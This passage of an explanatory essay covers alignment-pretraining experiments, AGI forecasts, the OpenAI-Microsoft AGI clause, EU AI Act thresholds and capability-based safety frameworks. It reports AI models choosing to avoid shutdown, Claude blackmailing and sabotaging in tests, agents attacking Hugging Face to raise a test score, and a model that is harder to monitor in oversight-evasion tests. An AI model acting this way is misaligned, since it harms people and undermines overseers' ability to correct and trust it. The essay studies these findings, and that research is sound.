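Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI, such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of harmful choices. They wrote their extra documents to match the first set of situations and kept the second set separate to see whether any effect would carry over.

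| Training text | Matching situations | Separate situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed, including evil machines such as HAL | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI clearly affected these models, and good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories, about 9 per cent of the training documents in all, and the extra documents included research papers and news articles. The models were also small and only had to choose between two written options.

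After further training as an assistant, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made harmful choices 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had seen the good examples. But the model with extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, deleting HAL from the training data could be a mistake.

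Anthropic found something similar in much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and relied on expectations about AI most likely learned from science fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training it on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

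Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, reported the finding for Euronews under a headline that is stronger than the evidence supports. Good stories could have helped even if bad ones did not cause the problem. Other remedies also worked. Examples in which the model avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 per cent.

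The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asked in National Geographic whether models that resist shutdown feel threatened or are imitating science fiction, and what difference it would make to us. It makes little difference to the person being blackmailed, but it matters a lot to developers. A model that is imitating HAL may improve if it is trained on stories about better machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, were trying to raise a test score, a goal they are unlikely to have picked up from science fiction.

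## How the choice of definition changes forecasts, contracts and safety rules

Forecasters, lawyers and regulators have had to decide what counts as AGI, or whether they need the term. Their choices can move the predicted date of AGI by decades, and for several years one choice affected how much money OpenAI owed Microsoft.

### Forecasts of different events

Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116, 69 years later,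 for occupations.

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. The 1,580 people in the analysis answered in December 2024, before the systems of 2026 existed. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

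The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do everything a plumber does, better and more cheaply, they can do plumbing, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that full automation of labour also requires economic deployment. But the survey told people answering either question to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so deployment should not explain the gap. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear. Perhaps people hear "task" and think of something short, like drafting a letter, but hear "occupation" and think of a surgeon.

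Turning the answers into one date also takes some judgement. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve choices. Suppose one researcher gives a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2050, while another gives 10 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by 2100. Averaging their 50 per cent dates gives 2070, but averaging their probabilities for 2050 gives a 50 per cent chance by that year. Sarma and colleagues add that the way a question is framed can move the result by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

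Other forecasters predict different events. Metaculus, a website where volunteers answer forecasting questions with detailed rules, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the "first general" AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at forecasting many subjects). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave an estimate to Axios.

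| Who gave the date, and when | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation, as above | 2098 |
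| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a Turing test and learning a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats about 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
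| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AGI, by which he usually means a system with all the cognitive abilities people have | 2030, possibly 2029 |

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's 2050 is the median date if that happens. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent, half of 80, so the date by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not must be later. They were also forecasting when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after machines reach that level.

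Definitions can't explain the whole spread of dates in the table, because the rows also differ in who answered and when. The two Metaculus questions are the easiest to compare because their forecasters are similar, and the question with harder tests has the later date. But a harder definition doesn't always come with a later date. The researchers' date for "every task" is eight years earlier than the panel's date, even though "every task" includes surgery and plumbing, which the panel's definition leaves out.

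### Words and facts

To tell whether a dispute is about facts or words, people can describe the event without the word "AGI" and see whether they still disagree. Greg Brockman and ARC Prize both accept GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar games, but only Brockman has said that AGI is here. Much of their disagreement is about what should count as AGI.

Forecasters can also disagree when they all answer the same question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study about whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a 20 per cent chance, and superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Agreeing on a definition of AGI would not remove this difference. When the superforecasters assumed that AI systems were already better than people at month-long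 research projects, their estimate rose to 18 per cent. Much of their doubt therefore seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research, which evaluators can test.

Similarly, Sarma and colleagues think definitions account for some of the disagreement among forecasts in general, but they also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

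People may use the term AGI differently even when they are given a definition. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, but only 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough to produce it. At least three respondents must therefore have said that AGI exists without agreeing that current methods are enough. Some may have answered that current methods "could" be enough, but that doubt is hard to reconcile with believing AGI already exists.

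### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover that system. The board could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by how it interpreted the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work". Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

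*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that, under a later contract from 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants could apply this test more easily than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than the range of work a system can do. A narrow system that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do any job might earn much less if competitors offered the same thing for almost nothing.

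In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also let Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI, so less depended on the panel's decision. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would still end. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030.

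The payments stopped depending on AGI six months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Willison interprets the wording about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. Brockman seemed to confirm this at Astra's launch in September, when, according to Siegler, he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

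Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) points out that Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" came only 129 days after the new contract. Under the old terms, a panel would have had to examine a formal declaration, and its agreement would have cost Microsoft money. By September Brockman could speak much more freely. His remark is therefore weaker evidence than a declaration under the old contract would have been, though he could still be right.

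TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that OpenAI's launch materials also left out results on GDPval, its own test of paid tasks from 44 occupations. GDPval uses short, self-contained tasks, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra could hold a job for a year. But it is probably the closest of OpenAI's tests to the charter's definition, and an expert panel would surely have wanted to see the results.

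The charter still matters outside that contract. In a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI of violating its charitable mission, which its charter describes as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Drew wrote in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that the term "AGI" was ever-present in the trial but had "eluded direct discussion".

### Why the EU regulates general-purpose models

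The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, based most duties on what a system was for. For example, software for choosing job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. This approach works badly for a large language model, which has no single purpose. One company trains the model and thousands of others build products on it, often for uses its maker never considered.

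Lawmakers therefore added duties for the makers of "general-purpose AI models". The final Act defines these as models that have "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition mainly requires breadth and doesn't require a model to match any group of people, so regulators needn't settle what "human-level" means. As a rough guide, the Commission looks for models that can generate text, speech, images or video and that took more than 10^23 operations to train. GPT-3 would probably have counted, even though it was poor at arithmetic.

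The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is one-fiftieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The Commission can also designate models below it. The makers of designated or presumed systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A count of operations is much easier to check than a claim about intelligence, but it is a crude measure of danger because it doesn't measure what a model can do, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations.

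Under these rules, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The United States government reviewed Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework that doesn't let it approve or block models in advance.

### Why developers use thresholds for particular abilities

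AI companies' own safety frameworks also mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or speeding up AI research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have set thresholds of this kind too.

Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI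 slowed Astra's release to do more safety testing and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities.

Testers can check a threshold of this kind by giving the model a protected network and seeing whether it gets in. If it does, engineers know that they should restrict hacking requests and guard the model against theft. If they knew only that Astra was an AGI, they would know very little about which safeguards it needs.

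Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named a particular ability, automating AI research, as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, some of the most dangerous models may never go on the market, where the Commission could evaluate them.

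### Dangerous tools and machines that are hard to control

A system can be dangerous long before it is general, so a safety rule that applies only to AGI would miss some dangerous systems. In 2022, researchers at a small pharmaceutical company reported changing a program that normally looked for safe medicines so that it favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 of them, including the nerve agent VX, though somebody would still have had to make the chemicals. The program couldn't read a lease or hold a conversation, so nobody would call it an AGI.

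An uneven ability profile creates a similar problem. The ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues exclude specialist knowledge, so they don't cover hacking. A model could go from average to superhuman at breaking into networks without gaining any points for it. A regulator who looked only at the total score might see no change even as the danger grew sharply.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, thinks generality still matters. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would ban the development of systems that have all three but allow powerful systems that lack at least one.

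He reasons that people can confine a tool if they know what it is for. The chemistry program could propose a poison, but it couldn't talk its owners out of deleting it or copy itself to another computer. A system that can plan, write code, persuade people and act for days without supervision has many ways round any one restriction, and its owners may not think of them all. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had the hacking skills, but the test became an attack on an outside company because they could also form a plan nobody had given them. OpenAI has a related difficulty with Astra, which it acknowledged was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. It called the decline serious.

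Aguirre's argument and the argument from narrow danger are mostly about different harms. The chemistry program is dangerous when a malicious person uses it, while a badly designed test was enough to make the July agents dangerous. Thresholds for particular abilities deal well with misuse, but could miss a system that is expert at nothing and still hard to stop. OpenAI's critical level partly allows for this because it already requires a system to be autonomous, working "without step-by-step human guidance."

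### Whether to drop the term or fix it

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers should pursue more specific goals. They worry that sharing the term makes people who want quite different things seem to agree. They also think the promise of a machine that can do everything lets researchers put off deciding which abilities are worth having, and who should decide. A hospital that wants fewer missed tumours, for example, can define success without using the term AGI.

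Sam Altman has also called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Tech Trenches. He may be right, but his company benefits from the term's appeal while avoiding a test it might fail.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues for keeping the term AGI but using it much more strictly. The paper examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under performance-based definitions but failed under those based on psychological testing or efficient learning. Economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The paper therefore recommends recording who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. A country could then judge an imported definition before basing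 its laws on it. The author chose and scored the definitions alone, so others still need to check whether the method gives consistent results.

The history of the Microsoft clause supports the recommendation. The clause became fairer when an independent panel replaced OpenAI's board as the judge of whether AGI had been reached. But the charter's definition stayed the same, so even a neutral panel would have struggled to decide what "most economically valuable work" included.

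Sarma and colleagues prefer to state the definition behind each forecast and to prepare for several possible futures. They suggest that governments should reconsider their plans when AI systems complete several-week software projects without help, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research, rather than when AGI arrives. If METR's estimate of week-long tasks is right and its trend continues, the first of these events could happen within months.

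This seems the better approach for laws and emergency plans, which can work without the term "AGI". But companies will probably keep announcing AGI, so investors and journalists still need to ask which definition the company is using and who has checked the result.

### A superhuman hacker with a poor memory

Suppose a company trains a broad language model with 10^26 operations. The model can break into well-defended networks faster than the best human teams and work for hours without guidance, but it can't retain anything after a session ends. Astra is somewhat like this hypothetical model. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software weaknesses, while its score on unfamiliar games fell substantially when it could carry forward only its notes.

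| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, from Hendrycks and colleagues | No; zero for long-term storage limits it to 90 per cent | A rule that applied only to AGI would require nothing |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, from the EU's AI Act | Presumably, because of its breadth and the size of its training run | Once it was on the EU market, its maker would have to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |
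| Critical cybersecurity capability, from OpenAI's framework | Yes | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |

The system's poor memory offers little protection, because it could save stolen passwords in notes for the next session, and many attacks would be over within one session anyway. If the company then repaired the memory and the system got full marks in all ten domains, it would become an AGI under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues. A rule based on that definition would then apply, although the system might be hardly any better at breaking into a hospital's computers. The other two results would stay the same.

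If the company had instead trained a system only to attack networks, the EU would probably not class it as a general-purpose model, so the duties for those models would not apply. The system would still be at OpenAI's critical level. Of the three definitions, only OpenAI's is based on the hacking ability itself, but it is part of OpenAI's own policy, which OpenAI can change. If another company built the system and used it only internally, OpenAI's policy wouldn't apply and the Commission would have no power to evaluate the system.
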